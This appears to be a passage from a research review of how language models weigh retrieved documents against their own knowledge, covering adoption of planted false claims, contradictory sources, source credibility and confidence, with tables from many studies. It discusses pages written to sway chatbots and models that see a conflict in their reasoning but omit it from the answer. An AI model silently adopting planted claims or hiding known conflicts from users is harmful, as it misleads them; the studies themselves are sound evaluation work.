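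| Model | Sentence alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% → 99% | 95% → 72% | 12% → 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% → 99% | 95% → 71% | 12% → 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% → 97% | 96% → 95% | 12% → 3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97% → 94% | 64% → 43% | 76% → 39% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95% → 72% | 85% → 54% | 56% → 27% |

When the models saw only the sentence, fame had almost no effect except on Llama. After the models had given their own answer, fame affected all of them except Gemini. Models may have needed their own answer in the input before their memory could offset the document's influence.

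These figures overstate how often a document overrode a correct answer, because without one the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly. But in a further test, Jeripity Venkata put the model's earlier answer and the false sentence in the same message, and GPT-5.5 still switched to the false answer for 98% of the questions it had got right. Claude did so for 93%.

### Deference to documents

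In the largest comparison, *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 27 models common-sense questions and arithmetic problems. Each came with a right or wrong assertion attributed to the user, a document, or both. When a model's own answer was right, it kept that answer on average only 31% of the time if a document was wrong and 41% of the time if the user was wrong. When a model was wrong and the document was right, it adopted the document's answer 90% of the time. Li and colleagues call most of the models "impressionable", meaning that they accept good and bad information alike.

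The models' probabilities moved along with their answers. On the common-sense questions, wrong assertions reduced the log-probability of the right answer by an average of 7.3 bits, which corresponds to dividing its probability by about 160. A right answer that began at 0.80 would fall to about 0.005. This is hard to dismiss as superficial politeness, but the comprehension-test problem remains, because a model that takes its task to be reporting what the document says would also shift its probabilities.

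Part of the deference to documents comes from the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The raw Llama models gave user assertions about 1.2 times the weight of document assertions, while the assistant versions gave them about 0.85 times. Qwen3 models moved in the same direction. Li and colleagues suggest that this training may reward models for relying on authoritative sources.

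The 27 models came from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, which newer systems have since overtaken. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open-weight models on university-level questions in health, economics and psychology. They kept the 86 of 150 questions that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time without documents, so the models clearly knew the answers. For each question, another language model wrote a document supporting a plausible wrong answer. When shown the document in a multiple-choice test, the models as a group chose the wrong answer in most cases. GPT-5.4 and Claude kept to what they already knew more often than the other models did.

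In about a third of the responses, the model pointed out that the document conflicted with what it knew. For all five models, these responses were much more likely to keep the right answer. This fits premise 1, because doubt and contradiction occur together. It does not prove that noticing the conflict caused the resistance, since an implausible document makes both more likely. When Luo and colleagues had the models use the documents in realistic writing tasks, the models flagged the least plausible documents in nearly all responses, but the most plausible in only about a quarter.

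The conflict also appeared more often in the reasoning of Gemini and the two open-weight models than in the short justification that a user would read. When it appeared only in the reasoning, the user would not learn that the model's memory contradicted the document.

### Telling a model to check

The last column of Jeripity Venkata's results shows how much the prompt matters. GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini adopted nearly every false sentence by default but few when told to rely on their own knowledge, so they already had the information to reject many of them. The two open-weight models followed the instruction less well. Much of the deference in these experiments may therefore come from how models judge what the user wants, and developers can change that judgment.

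In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 500 questions, each with a common misconception as its only document, such as the claim that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. The model answered 15.0% correctly. The researchers did not run the same questions without documents, so the drop from its unaided score is unknown. Accuracy rose to 62.0% when they had the model write out the document's answer and its own, compare them, find the statement responsible for any conflict and judge whether it violated established history or science.

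On a larger set of 2,250 questions, the same procedure raised accuracy with altered documents from 63.0% to 78.1% but lowered it with correct ones from 84.9% to 67.2%. At those rates, it would raise overall accuracy only if more than about 54% of the documents were altered. With a simpler instruction to override the document when it conflicted with established facts, accuracy with altered documents was 73.5%.

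Training can produce a similar trade-off. Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a mix of right and wrong assertions. After training, the model kept its right answers against wrong assertions 67% of the time, up from 18%, but accepted accurate corrections 65% of the time, down from 92%.

A model that follows a document against its memory is not always reasoning badly. Suppose its memory is right with probability *m* and documents are right with probability *d*, independently of each other. When the two disagree, the odds that the document is the right one are

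*d*(1 − *m*) : *m*(1 − *d*)

If *d* is 0.95 and *m* is 0.80, the document is right nearly five times as often as the memory. If *m* is 0.99, the memory is right about five times as often. A sensible reader should therefore trust the document on subjects it knows moderately well and trust its memory on those it knows best. By this standard, the 99% adoption rate for famous subjects is a mistake unless documents are extremely reliable, but some of the deference on obscure subjects is reasonable. The experiments also make deference look worse than it is in ordinary use, because they include far more false documents than a normal search would return.

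### Real web pages

Most of this evidence comes from passages that researchers or language models wrote for the purpose. Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared two widely used sets of such passages with real ones. They took 1,329 claims that fact-checkers had examined, searched the web for evidence on each, and had people label 5,490 claim-and-passage pairs from the results. Half of the passages the search returned took no clear position or held too little information to settle the claim, whereas artificial passages nearly always give a definite answer.

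The artificial sets contained far more direct contradictions of a model's memory than the real passages did, and they exaggerated how much documents influence models. They also exaggerated the opposite reaction, in which a document moves a model away from the answer it supports. Du and colleagues had found assertive wording more persuasive in artificial text, but in real passages no single property of that kind explained much of the models' behaviour. Properties related to the source mattered more.

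This casts more doubt on the exact laboratory figures than on the general pattern. An adoption rate of 98% for one clear false sentence does not mean that a chatbot will accept 98% of false web pages, many of which are vague, long or irrelevant. But Germain's page was short and definite, much like an artificial passage, and so are many pages written to influence chatbots. The real passages all concerned claims that fact-checkers had already examined, so they are of limited use for predicting how chatbots treat claims nobody has checked.

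Do, Taleka and colleagues (2026), in *IRB*, offer a more favourable view of recent models. They built 1,000 questions from Wikipedia sentences and the web pages those sentences cite, then tested models when the search failed to find all the right pages. GPT-5's share of correct answers fell from 82.7% to 55.4%, but its share of wrong answers rose only from 15.5% to 18.1%, because it declined to answer much more often. Do and colleagues report that models which already knew the answer usually kept to it. However, the pages the failed searches returned did not necessarily state anything false, and ignoring an irrelevant page is easier than rejecting one that gives a clear wrong answer.

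### How much of premise 1 survives

These results raise an objection to the whole argument about uncontested claims. If models adopt a document's false claims even when their stored knowledge contradicts them, then claims that nothing contradicts are not a special weakness. The objection is largely correct for a single clear statement and a plain prompt. GPT-5.5 adopted 99% of false sentences about obscure subjects and 99% of those about famous ones, so stored knowledge gave famous subjects no extra protection.

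The objection has less force once something prompts the model to use what it knows. After GPT-5.5 had given its own answer, the difference between obscure and famous subjects was 24 points. In ClashEval, models were less likely to adopt a document's claim when they were more confident in their own answer, and this held for all six kinds of question. Memory can therefore make a model doubt a document, but it does so unreliably, and works best when the fact is well known and the error is large. It is less certain that memory is the main cause of doubt, because few of these experiments separate a remembered fact from a general sense that a claim is absurd.

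None of these studies directly compares contested with uncontested claims. Researchers need questions with known answers, so even the obscure subjects they choose have Wikipedia pages. A model may therefore have trained on the right answer even if it can't recall it.

The remedies nevertheless affect the two kinds of claim differently. Comparing confidence with and without a document, or listing the model's own answer beside the document's, can expose an error only if the model has some relevant knowledge. It had none about the hot-dog ranking. Telling a chatbot to trust its own knowledge in that case would make it guess or decline to answer, and it would decline just as often on the village library's correct opening hours. As developers get better at making models use what they know, it should become harder to get a model to accept false claims about familiar subjects, but it will remain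 about as easy to get it to accept false claims that conflict with nothing in its memory.

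## Retrieved documents that contradict each other

When a model has no prior information about a subject, only another document can contradict the page it has found. If premise 1 is right, a second document that disagrees should lower the model's confidence in the first. Whether it does depends on three abilities. Suppose a search returns both Thomas Germain's ranking and the BBC article that exposed it. The model *notices* the conflict if it works out that the two pages can't both be right, which researchers test by asking it directly or by reading its reasoning. It *reports* the conflict if its answer tells the user that the sources disagree. It *resolves* the conflict correctly if it accepts the BBC's account.

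A model can have any of these abilities without the others. One that reads only the BBC article gets the answer right without detecting the conflict. Another may detect the conflict but not mention it, or report it and then accept Germain's claim. An experiment that counts only right answers can't distinguish these cases.

Probability theory sets a standard for how much the second document should change the probability the model gives a claim. Suppose each document is right about a yes-or-no claim with probability *d*, independently of the other. A document that supports the claim multiplies the odds in its favour by *d*/(1 − *d*), and one that contradicts it multiplies them by (1 − *d*)/*d*. The two factors cancel out, so the model should return to the probability it started with. If *d* is 0.9 and the model starts at 0.50, the first document raises the probability to 0.90 and the second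 brings it back to 0.50. If the model has no other information on the subject, it should stay undecided and say why.

### Early experiments

Longpre and colleagues had given their models a single altered passage. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, gave similar models up to 100 passages from Wikipedia. On average, about 17 to 22 of the 100 contained the right answer. The researchers replaced it in a quarter, half, three quarters or all of these. When they altered a random half, the main model still gave the right answer more often than the replacement, by 52% to 25% on one set of questions and by 59% to 15% on another. It had answered all of these questions correctly beforehand, so Chen and colleagues concluded that it was using its memory to break ties between documents.

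The model also relied on only a few of the passages. Altering the top-ranked quarter of them changed about 30% of the answers, while altering a random quarter changed 8%. A contradiction in a lower-ranked passage had little effect on the model's answer, even though the passage was in its input.

The model's confidence barely reflected the conflict. On the first set of questions, the probability of the right answer fell in 48% of cases when the researchers altered a quarter of the passages, and in 52% when they altered all of them. They also trained a separate program to detect conflicts and withhold the answer. It scored 98.6% on artificial conflicts like those it had trained on, but only 13.6% on conflicts that arose because a question had more than one meaning.

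In another test, the researchers negated statements, for example by changing a sentence about the Buffalo Bills winning their division in 1995 to state that they had not won it. When they negated every sentence that gave the answer, the model still gave the original answer to 71% of the questions. A refutation has to repeat the claim it refutes, and this model often answered from the repeated words despite the denial.

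Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, studied questions on which real web pages disagree, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed each model one paragraph supporting yes and one supporting no, in both orders, and recorded its answer. A paragraph's *win rate* was the share of these pairings in which the model gave the answer that paragraph supported. They then edited the paragraphs. Adding a line that said the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially, while adding references or more confident wording had no effect or lowered it. Wan and colleagues also asked the models to rate how convincing each paragraph was on its own, but the ratings barely predicted which paragraphs won.

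The models had to answer yes or no, so they couldn't report a disagreement even if they noticed one. They also saw no web addresses or dates, which a careful reader would use to choose between two pages. The experiment shows which side models take when they must choose, and shows that their choice had little to do with the quality of the evidence.

### Noticing without reporting

Recent models are much better at telling whether a document supports or contradicts a claim. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, assembled 2,293 claims, each with a set of documents. For 1,280 of the claims, at least one document supported the claim and at least one contradicted it. Gemini 3.5 Flash, checking each claim against one document at a time, found 90% of these conflicts and falsely reported a conflict in only 2% of the remaining cases. Liu and colleagues examined 50 of its apparent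 errors and attributed 28 to faulty labels in the data. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) similarly reports that a model looking for contradictions found about 85% of them, whether a contradiction stood alone or appeared among five consistent claims.

In those tests the researchers asked the model to look for conflicts, which people who ask a chatbot a question seldom do. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, tested ordinary answers instead. They ran 458 questions through Google and had annotators read the results, about nine per question, and decide whether and why they disagreed. The reason matters because it determines what a good answer looks like:

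| How the results relate | Questions | Suitable answer |
|---|---|---|
| They agree | 161 | State the answer plainly |
| They cover different aspects or meanings of the question | 115 | Combine them |
| Opinions or research findings conflict | 115 | Set out each side neutrally |
| Some are out of date | 62 | Give the latest information |
| Some are false | 5 | Leave them out |

With a plain prompt, the models gave a suitable kind of answer to between 59% and 68% of the questions. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning mode on, gave one to only 36% of the questions where opinions or findings conflicted. Its other answers to these questions presented only one side or heavily favored one.

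The models did better at including the right answer. When a question had only one right answer, 87% to 92% of responses included it. But these figures overstate how often the models resolved a conflict, because a response counted even if it also included a wrong answer. One response about the television series *Prison Break* gave the true premiere date of the fifth season, then added a false date from another page as though both were correct.

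When Cattan and colleagues told the models why the results disagreed, the share of suitable answers rose by an average of 24 points. On conflicting opinions, Gemini's share rose from 36% to 88%. It reached 73% when Gemini classified the disagreement itself before answering, although no model chose the right category more than about 65% of the time. The models could evidently write a balanced answer, but often didn't unless the prompt mentioned the disagreement. Looking for conflicts had a small drawback, since it made Gemini slightly less likely to give a plain answer when the results agreed. The study included only five cases of false information, so it provides little evidence about planted claims.

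Prompts that ask for caution do not reliably have the same effect. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B web pages that disagreed on 100 controversial questions and asked for a three-paragraph report on each. Between 51% and 54% of the claims in the reports were supported by some pages and contradicted by others. An instruction to hedge and acknowledge conflicts lowered this only to between 50% and 52%, and a longer list of rules raised it to 56% for Qwen. The measure is somewhat harsh, because a report that attributes opposite views to two different sources may count as making two one-sided claims. Even so, models of this generation find most conflicts when asked to, but leave many of them out of their own writing.

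### When a prompt asks for one name

The clearest example of models not mentioning a contradiction comes from *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (Östling and Kurfalı, 2026). The researchers hid two contradictory sentences in collections of real news articles of about 1,000 to 25,000 words, in English, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. One sentence might say that John Delcroft was the original lead vocalist of a band called Cinderfax, and the other that it was John Ashwren. The band and both singers are invented, so the models could not use prior knowledge to choose between them. The researchers then asked 12 models who the vocalist was.

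Almost every answer gave only one of the two names. In the shortest collections, when the two sentences were in different languages, the models mentioned both names in 85 of 28,800 answers. GPT-5.2 never did so in its 2,400 answers.

The prompt could have caused this, because it included an instruction to answer with only the full name. Östling and Kurfalı removed that instruction and repeated the short test with two of the models. GPT-5.2 then mentioned both names in 1,113 of 3,000 answers, up from 2, counting collections in a single language as well. With the instruction, it had left out many conflicts that it was able to notice, but it still gave a single name in 63% of its answers without it. GPT-5 Nano mentioned both names in 367 of 3,000 short tests and in 12 of 3,000 when the articles ran to 25,000 words.

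These models ran at their lowest reasoning setting, and more reasoning would probably help. Östling and Kurfalı cite work in which leading models found somewhat more than half of the contradictions when told to look for them. But users often want just a name, and many products run with little reasoning to save time and money.

The models had no background knowledge of the band and so no good basis for choosing either singer, and irrelevant features sometimes determined the choice. To test for language bias, the researchers swapped the languages of the two sentences and asked again. In the longest collections, the models chose the same language both times in about a third of comparisons. In 120 comparisons between English and Russian, GPT-5 Mini chose the English sentence both times in 93 and the Russian one both times in 4.

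### The same false claim, alone and contradicted

Premise 1 calls for a direct comparison, in which a model sees a false claim alone and then sees it again with one document that contradicts it. Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025), in *HealthContradict*, come close. They collected 920 pairs of real web documents that give opposite answers to health questions, such as whether coffee helps people lose weight. Experts had settled the right answer to each question from scientific evidence. Each model answered yes or no with no document, with either document alone, and with both in each order. The table gives the percentage of right answers:

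| Model | No document | Wrong one alone | Both, right one first | Both, wrong one first | Right one alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 64.5 | 94.5 | 81.1 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80.2 | 42.3 | 83.3 | 78.8 | 95.5 |
| Meditron3-8B | 82.4 | 60.8 | 79.6 | 79.8 | 91.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.3 | 54.7 | 66.0 | 68.5 | 76.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.9 | 37.8 | 59.6 | 54.4 | 70.0 |

Adding the right document to the wrong one raised every model's score in the table by at least 11 points. GPT-4.1 mini and Meditron3, a medical model built from Llama, ended close to their scores with no document, as they should if two equally reliable documents cancel out. When the right document came first, GPT-4o scored higher than it had with no document. The order of the documents changed GPT-4o's score by 13 points, though order shouldn't matter.

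A contradiction also makes models less likely to accept true claims. Adding the wrong document to the right one lowered GPT-4.1 mini's score by 12 to 17 points, while adding the right one to the wrong one raised it by 36 to 41. The difference probably comes from memory, since the model answered 80% of the questions correctly with no document. A contradiction helped much less when a model made little use of either document. The smallest Llama model in the study mostly answered yes whatever it read, and the right document improved its score by less than two points.

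This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of contradiction. Most of the models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so even the wrong document on its own contradicted something they had learned, which made its claim contested by the definition used for Germain's ranking. The prompt also instructed the models to answer from the documents, so some of the wrong answers may reflect that instruction more than belief. And because the questions were yes-or-no, a second document that contradicted the wrong answer also supplied the right one.

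*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) partly avoids the first of these problems. It tested AI agents that answer questions using only a shared store of notes. When the store held one false note and no true one on the same point, the agents repeated the false claim in 97% to 99% of 553 tests. When the store also held a true note, they gave only the false claim in 15% of 160 tests and mentioned both claims in 46 more. The false claim appeared in 16% of answers from the proprietary models and 60% of answers from the Qwen models.

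The drop from about 98% is the largest reported effect of a contradiction, but the contradiction wasn't the only difference between the tests. All the tests with a true note came from one type of scenario, the only type in which a later message confirmed the truth. The protection also weakened as false notes accumulated. With three or more false notes against one true note, the agents gave only the false claim in 42% of tests.

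None of these studies does everything a clean experiment would. Such an experiment would use false claims about subjects that no model could know about. It would present each claim alone, then with an unrelated document, then with a document of similar length and apparent quality that contradicted it. It would repeat this with true claims, and record the model's answer, its confidence and any mention of the conflict.

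A fall in acceptance does not prove that a model has doubts. In the tests with the invented band, almost every answer gave exactly one of the two names, and each name appeared in about half of the answers on average. If Delcroft had been the true vocalist and Ashwren a planted name, the contradiction would have roughly halved how often the models gave the planted name without making them any less certain, and users who received the wrong name would have had no warning.

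### What happens to confidence

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, measured this effect on confidence. They compared two models with the principles of Bayesian epistemology, which require confidence to rise with supporting evidence and fall with evidence against. For each question they began with a passage that supported the right answer. They made *incomplete* evidence by deleting about half of its sentences and *conflicting* evidence by replacing every sentence with one that opposed it. For *contradictory* evidence, they kept the whole passage and added opposing sentences, half as many as the originals. The models then stated how confident they were in their answers. These are the average results for science questions, in percent:

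| Evidence | GPT-3.5 confidence | GPT-3.5 accuracy | GPT-4o confidence | GPT-4o accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 67.0 | 92.5 | 73.0 |
| Supporting | 94.3 | 84.1 | 98.6 | 91.5 |
| Incomplete | 92.8 | 77.0 | 94.8 | 82.0 |
| Conflicting | 82.7 | 57.2 | 87.5 | 67.5 |
| Contradictory | 94.5 | 84.7 | 97.7 | 90.5 |

Both models were about as confident with the contradictory passage as with the original, and considerably more confident than with no passage. Kim and colleagues suggest that the models filtered out the false sentences, which is plausible because accuracy also remained high. True sentences outnumbered false ones by two to one, but confidence stayed high even when the numbers were equal. A reader who can tell which sentences are false has good reason to remain confident. But if confidence is the same for consistent and contradictory passages, it can't alert a user to the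 conflict.

Confidence fell when all the evidence was wrong, but not reliably. On science questions, GPT-3.5's confidence fell by about 2 points and its accuracy by about 10. On mathematical word problems, its confidence rose from 74% to 93% while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. Only GPT-4o's confidence fell by a statistically significant amount. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are both old models, but Zhang and colleagues found a similar contrast between smaller models when they measured the probabilities of yes and no answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave its answers a probability close to 1 whether the documents were right, wrong or in conflict. The probabilities from Meditron3, a medical version of the same model, were more spread out when the documents disagreed. This difference suggests that further training can make confidence respond to conflict.

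### When the model registers the conflict

Most of the failures in these experiments begin before a model weighs one document against another. Luo and colleagues studied conflicts between a document and the model's memory, rather than between two documents. They call it *silent adoption* when a model follows a false document without mentioning a conflict, and *flagged adoption* when it mentions the conflict and follows the document anyway. Silent adoption was more common, but flagged adoption also occurred, most visibly in Gemini and Qwen, so noticing a conflict doesn't guarantee the right answer.

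Liu and colleagues tested whether pointing out conflicts to a model improves its answers. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, and gave each model ten documents from a Google search. The model answered, checked its claims against each document, received a list of the conflicts and answered again. Accuracy for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rose from 84.9% to 89.0%, while a general instruction to attend to the evidence raised it only to 86.8%. On the questions where the check found a conflict, the second attempt corrected 74% of Gemini's wrong answers and made 3% of its right answers wrong. For GPT-4.1 mini, the figures were 37% and 4%. Some of the gain may come from having a second attempt, because the models given only the instruction answered once.

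A contradicting document protects a model against a false claim only if the model detects the conflict. Otherwise the document just adds a rival answer, and the outcome depends on things such as the document's position in the input, its search rank or what the model has memorized. Detecting the conflict can also lead a model to a wrong answer. One model first answered correctly that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it. After reviewing the conflict, it switched to the wrong answer because several authoritative-looking documents stated that chewing gum was illegal.

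When a model has no memory of an obscure subject, it may have no sound way to choose between two contradictory documents, but it can still report that they disagree. Katie Notopoulos's rival page contradicted Germain's, yet the chatbot kept naming him. If its search returned both pages, it could have told users that two reporters each claimed the title on their own websites.

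## How models judge the credibility of a single source

When a search returns only one relevant page on a subject the model knows nothing about, the model can judge the page's credibility only from clues in its text and address: who published it, how they write, and whether their figures are possible. Thomas Germain's ranking, for example, appeared on his own website and put him first. According to Premise 2, models give such clues too little weight when they accept a lone source.

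Bayes' theorem gives a standard for how much a model should trust a source. If a source would make a claim with probability *h* when the claim is true and *f* when it is false, then seeing the source make the claim should multiply the odds that it is true by *h*/*f*. For a careful encyclopedia, the ratio might be 50, which would raise the probability of a claim from 50% to 98%. For a story with made-up details, the ratio is close to 1, so the probability should stay near 50%.

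A model can fail to meet this standard because it misjudges the source, or because it judges the source correctly but doesn't use that judgement in its answer. Better information about sources would fix only the first problem.

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested whether models distinguish between real news sites by reliability. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, many of them obscure, such as the ratio of teachers to pupils in Angola in 1984. After each answer, they told the model that a particular site gave a figure between a third of the true value and three times it, then asked the model to answer again. The 132 sites varied widely in reliability, according to a score that combines several rating systems. Over nearly 670,000 trials, models changed their answers about as much for unreliable sites as for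 reliable ones. A site's popularity affected their answers roughly twice as much as its reliability, though neither had much effect. Larger and newer models were better at accepting figures that improved their answers, but no better at distinguishing reliable sites from unreliable ones.

The models' discernment improved somewhat when the researchers had them rate a site's reliability before answering again, so they probably had knowledge they were not using. The result may also understate the models' ability, because a news site's general rating is a poor guide to whether its statistics on Angolan schools are correct.

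### The SMeL Test

In *The SMeL Test* (short for Synthetic Media Literacy), Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) more clearly separated knowing which sources are credible from using that knowledge. They invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, then had GPT-4o write documents about them in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction, each with a matching web address. Since the subjects don't exist, no model could check a document against its memory. Every prompt also contained irrelevant web pages and told the model to evaluate the sources and discard the less trustworthy ones.

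The test has three tasks:

- **Ignoring dubious sources.** The input holds one relevant document, from the anonymous forum 4chan, a fan-fiction site or an unidentified author. The model has to answer a question that the document happens to answer, such as the size of an agency's budget. The right response is "I don't know".
- **Resolving contradictions.** A trustworthy document gives a slightly different figure from the untrustworthy one, and the model should give the trustworthy figure.
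- **Active filtering.** The model writes a summary from a trustworthy and an untrustworthy document, each with a fact of its own. The summary fails if it includes the untrustworthy document's fact.

These are the error rates when fan fiction was the untrustworthy source and Britannica, where present, the trustworthy one:

| Model | Fan fiction alone | Britannica contradicts it | Summary of both, no contradiction |
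|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| Claude 3.7 | 99.8% | 14.0% | 79.0% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |
| o3-mini | 98.3% | 4.2% | 26.2% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

Gemini did best with a single source, but it still repeated 37% of the claims from 4chan and 47% of those from unidentified authors. Every other model repeated at least 83%, whatever the source. Yet all the models could identify the better sources when Ahdritz and Kleiman asked about source quality separately.

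OpenAI's o3 repeated the fan fiction almost every time when it was the only source and almost never when Britannica contradicted it. When Britannica was present but did not mention the point, o3 included the invented detail in about half of its summaries. This is close to the direct comparison needed for premise 1, using claims that no model could have known about. It isn't exact, because a model is likely to include more in a summary than in a one-line answer, and because the contradicting document also supplied a better answer, whereas with the fan fiction alone the only alternative was to give no answer.

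A model can judge a source correctly in its reasoning and then fail to apply that judgement in its answer. In one case, Gemini noted in its reasoning that fan fiction was not a factual source and that it should use the story's details only if another document supported them. No other document did, and Gemini's draft mentioned grants in general terms. But its finished summary named the "Climate Resilience Grant Program", which existed only in the story.

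Ahdritz and Kleiman repeated the contradiction test with 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site. They inserted a trivial conflicting detail into each pair, such as the colour of someone's shirt. Llama 3.3 70B failed to give the Reuters version 43% of the time and GPT-4o 29%. Gemini failed 24% of the time, mostly because it answered "I don't know". When the researchers asked why, it typically explained that the articles disagreed, even though it also said that Reuters was more trustworthy.

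The single-source results have two weaknesses. The prompt allowed only an answer or "I don't know", so a model could not give the figure and attribute it to a fan-fiction story, as a careful writer might. The task also never presented a trustworthy source on its own. Gemini may have declined so often partly because it rejects any single document, even a reliable one.

### Impossible statistics

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested whether models examine the evidence a source presents, rather than only outward signs of quality such as a web address. They wrote workplace message threads in which four sources estimated customer retention, the return on advertising or the prevalence of a disease. They varied how one source, such as an analyst, presented an estimate, and sometimes had that source report statistics that the described study could not have produced.

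In the retention thread, the analyst might report a rate of 75% from a sample of 2,400, with a 95% confidence interval from 74.97% to 75.03%. The usual formula gives the width that such an interval should have:

2 × 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 0.035

That is 3.5 percentage points, while the analyst's interval is 0.06 points wide. An interval that narrow would require a sample of about eight million.

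When Pradhan and Goley showed six models a flawed claim by itself and asked for a statistical review, the models criticised it every time. They also criticised every valid claim, so criticism alone doesn't show that a model found the flaw. The models identified the impossible interval in 95% to 100% of reviews, but no model identified the flaw in the advertising claim in more than 23%. That flaw was a *p*-value (the chance of so strong a result if the advertising had no effect) too small for the study's design.

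The models then had to estimate the figure from the whole thread. Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence as

(*y* − *c*) / (*a* − *c*)

where *y* is the model's estimate, *a* the analyst's and *c* the average of the others. A value of 0 means that the model followed the other sources, and 1 that it followed the analyst. In one thread the others put retention at about 82% and the analyst at 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked that the analyst's interval was suspiciously tight, then settled on 52% to 55%, an influence of between 0.8 and 0.9. On average, when the other sources all disagreed with the analyst, Claude Opus 4.5 gave the analyst an influence of 0.68 with valid statistics and 0.67 with impossible ones. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 0.58 and 0.48.

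The researchers also asked which source the models would rely on most. The table gives the range across the six models when no other source agreed with the analyst:

| What the analyst gave | Share choosing the analyst as most credible |
|---|---|
| A bare estimate | 7–36% |
| A suitable method, no statistics | 62–98% |
| A suitable method, valid statistics | 78–100% |
| A suitable method, impossible statistics | 76–100% |
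| An unsuitable method in technical jargon, with statistics | 26–78% |

Most of the increase from 7–36% to 76–100% came from describing a suitable method, which is a fair reason for trust. The impossible statistics were therefore less persuasive than the increase suggests. The models' mistake was to let impossible figures reduce that trust so little. Opus penalized such figures slightly, choosing the analyst 97% of the time without statistics and 84% with impossible ones.

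Sonnet's remark about the interval was unusual. In the retention threads, the five models whose reasoning was visible questioned the impossible figures in only 12% to 29% of cases, and they endorsed the analyst anyway roughly half the time or more. So in most cases the models never made the judgement. Evidence from inside two open-weight models fits this. Pradhan and Goley trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity whether statistics were possible. The classifiers scored about 0.87 on average when the model read one claim alone, but only 0.52 for one model and 0.56 for the other when it read the thread. Guessing would score 0.5.

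Telling the models to verify each source's statistics helped some of them. Pradhan and Goley conclude that such prompts only make models more sceptical of everything. Sonnet's results fit that conclusion, since its trust fell by 0.15 for sources with impossible statistics and by 0.17 for sources with valid ones. The conclusion is too strong for Opus, whose trust fell by 0.24 for sources with impossible statistics but by only 0.05 for sources with valid ones.

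This means that models can criticise the source of a lone claim, but need a task that calls for it. Asking a chatbot for a retention rate doesn't call for a statistical review. But the experiment changed the task and the number of sources at the same time, so it doesn't show how carefully a model would examine the analyst's claim if it were the only one and the question were ordinary.

### Professional wording

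Mahmud Omar and colleagues looked for a similar effect in medicine, in a study published in The Lancet Digital Health in February 2026. According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, they tested models on real hospital discharge summaries with one fabricated recommendation added, common health myths from Reddit, and 300 short clinical scenarios written by physicians. One summary advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models treated this as ordinary medical guidance.

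Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that, with neutral wording, models accepted 46.1% of the false claims in discharge summaries and 8.9% of those from Reddit. Dennstädt gives the number of models as 20, while Mount Sinai mentions nine. The professional format may not explain the whole gap, because the two sets contained different claims. Models had probably read refutations of the common myths from Reddit during training, but nobody had refuted the recommendations that a researcher had just made up for the discharge summaries. Some of the gap may therefore come from whether the claims had been contested.

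Changes in wording provide cleaner evidence, because the claim stays the same. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* reports that the researchers presented each claim once neutrally and ten times with a fallacious argument attached. Dennstädt reports that models accepted claims more often when the prompt said an experienced senior clinician had confirmed them. When the prompt said many people supported the claim, acceptance fell by almost 20 percentage points on average. The models seem to have treated authority as evidence for a claim and popularity as a warning sign.

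Trusting professional language is not foolish in itself, because most discharge summaries are accurate, but anyone can imitate the style.

### When the prompt gives the source's record

Models might judge a source better if they were told how reliable it is. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested this in October 2026 on two Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and on the Terra and Luna versions of GPT-5.6. They took multiple-choice questions the models had answered correctly and added that an independent source, right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, had chosen a particular wrong answer. The models adopted the source's answer more often when its stated accuracy was higher.

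A month earlier, *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) reported a less uniform pattern with the same three levels of accuracy. The table gives the rate at which each model adopted the wrong answer:

| Model | Source right 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

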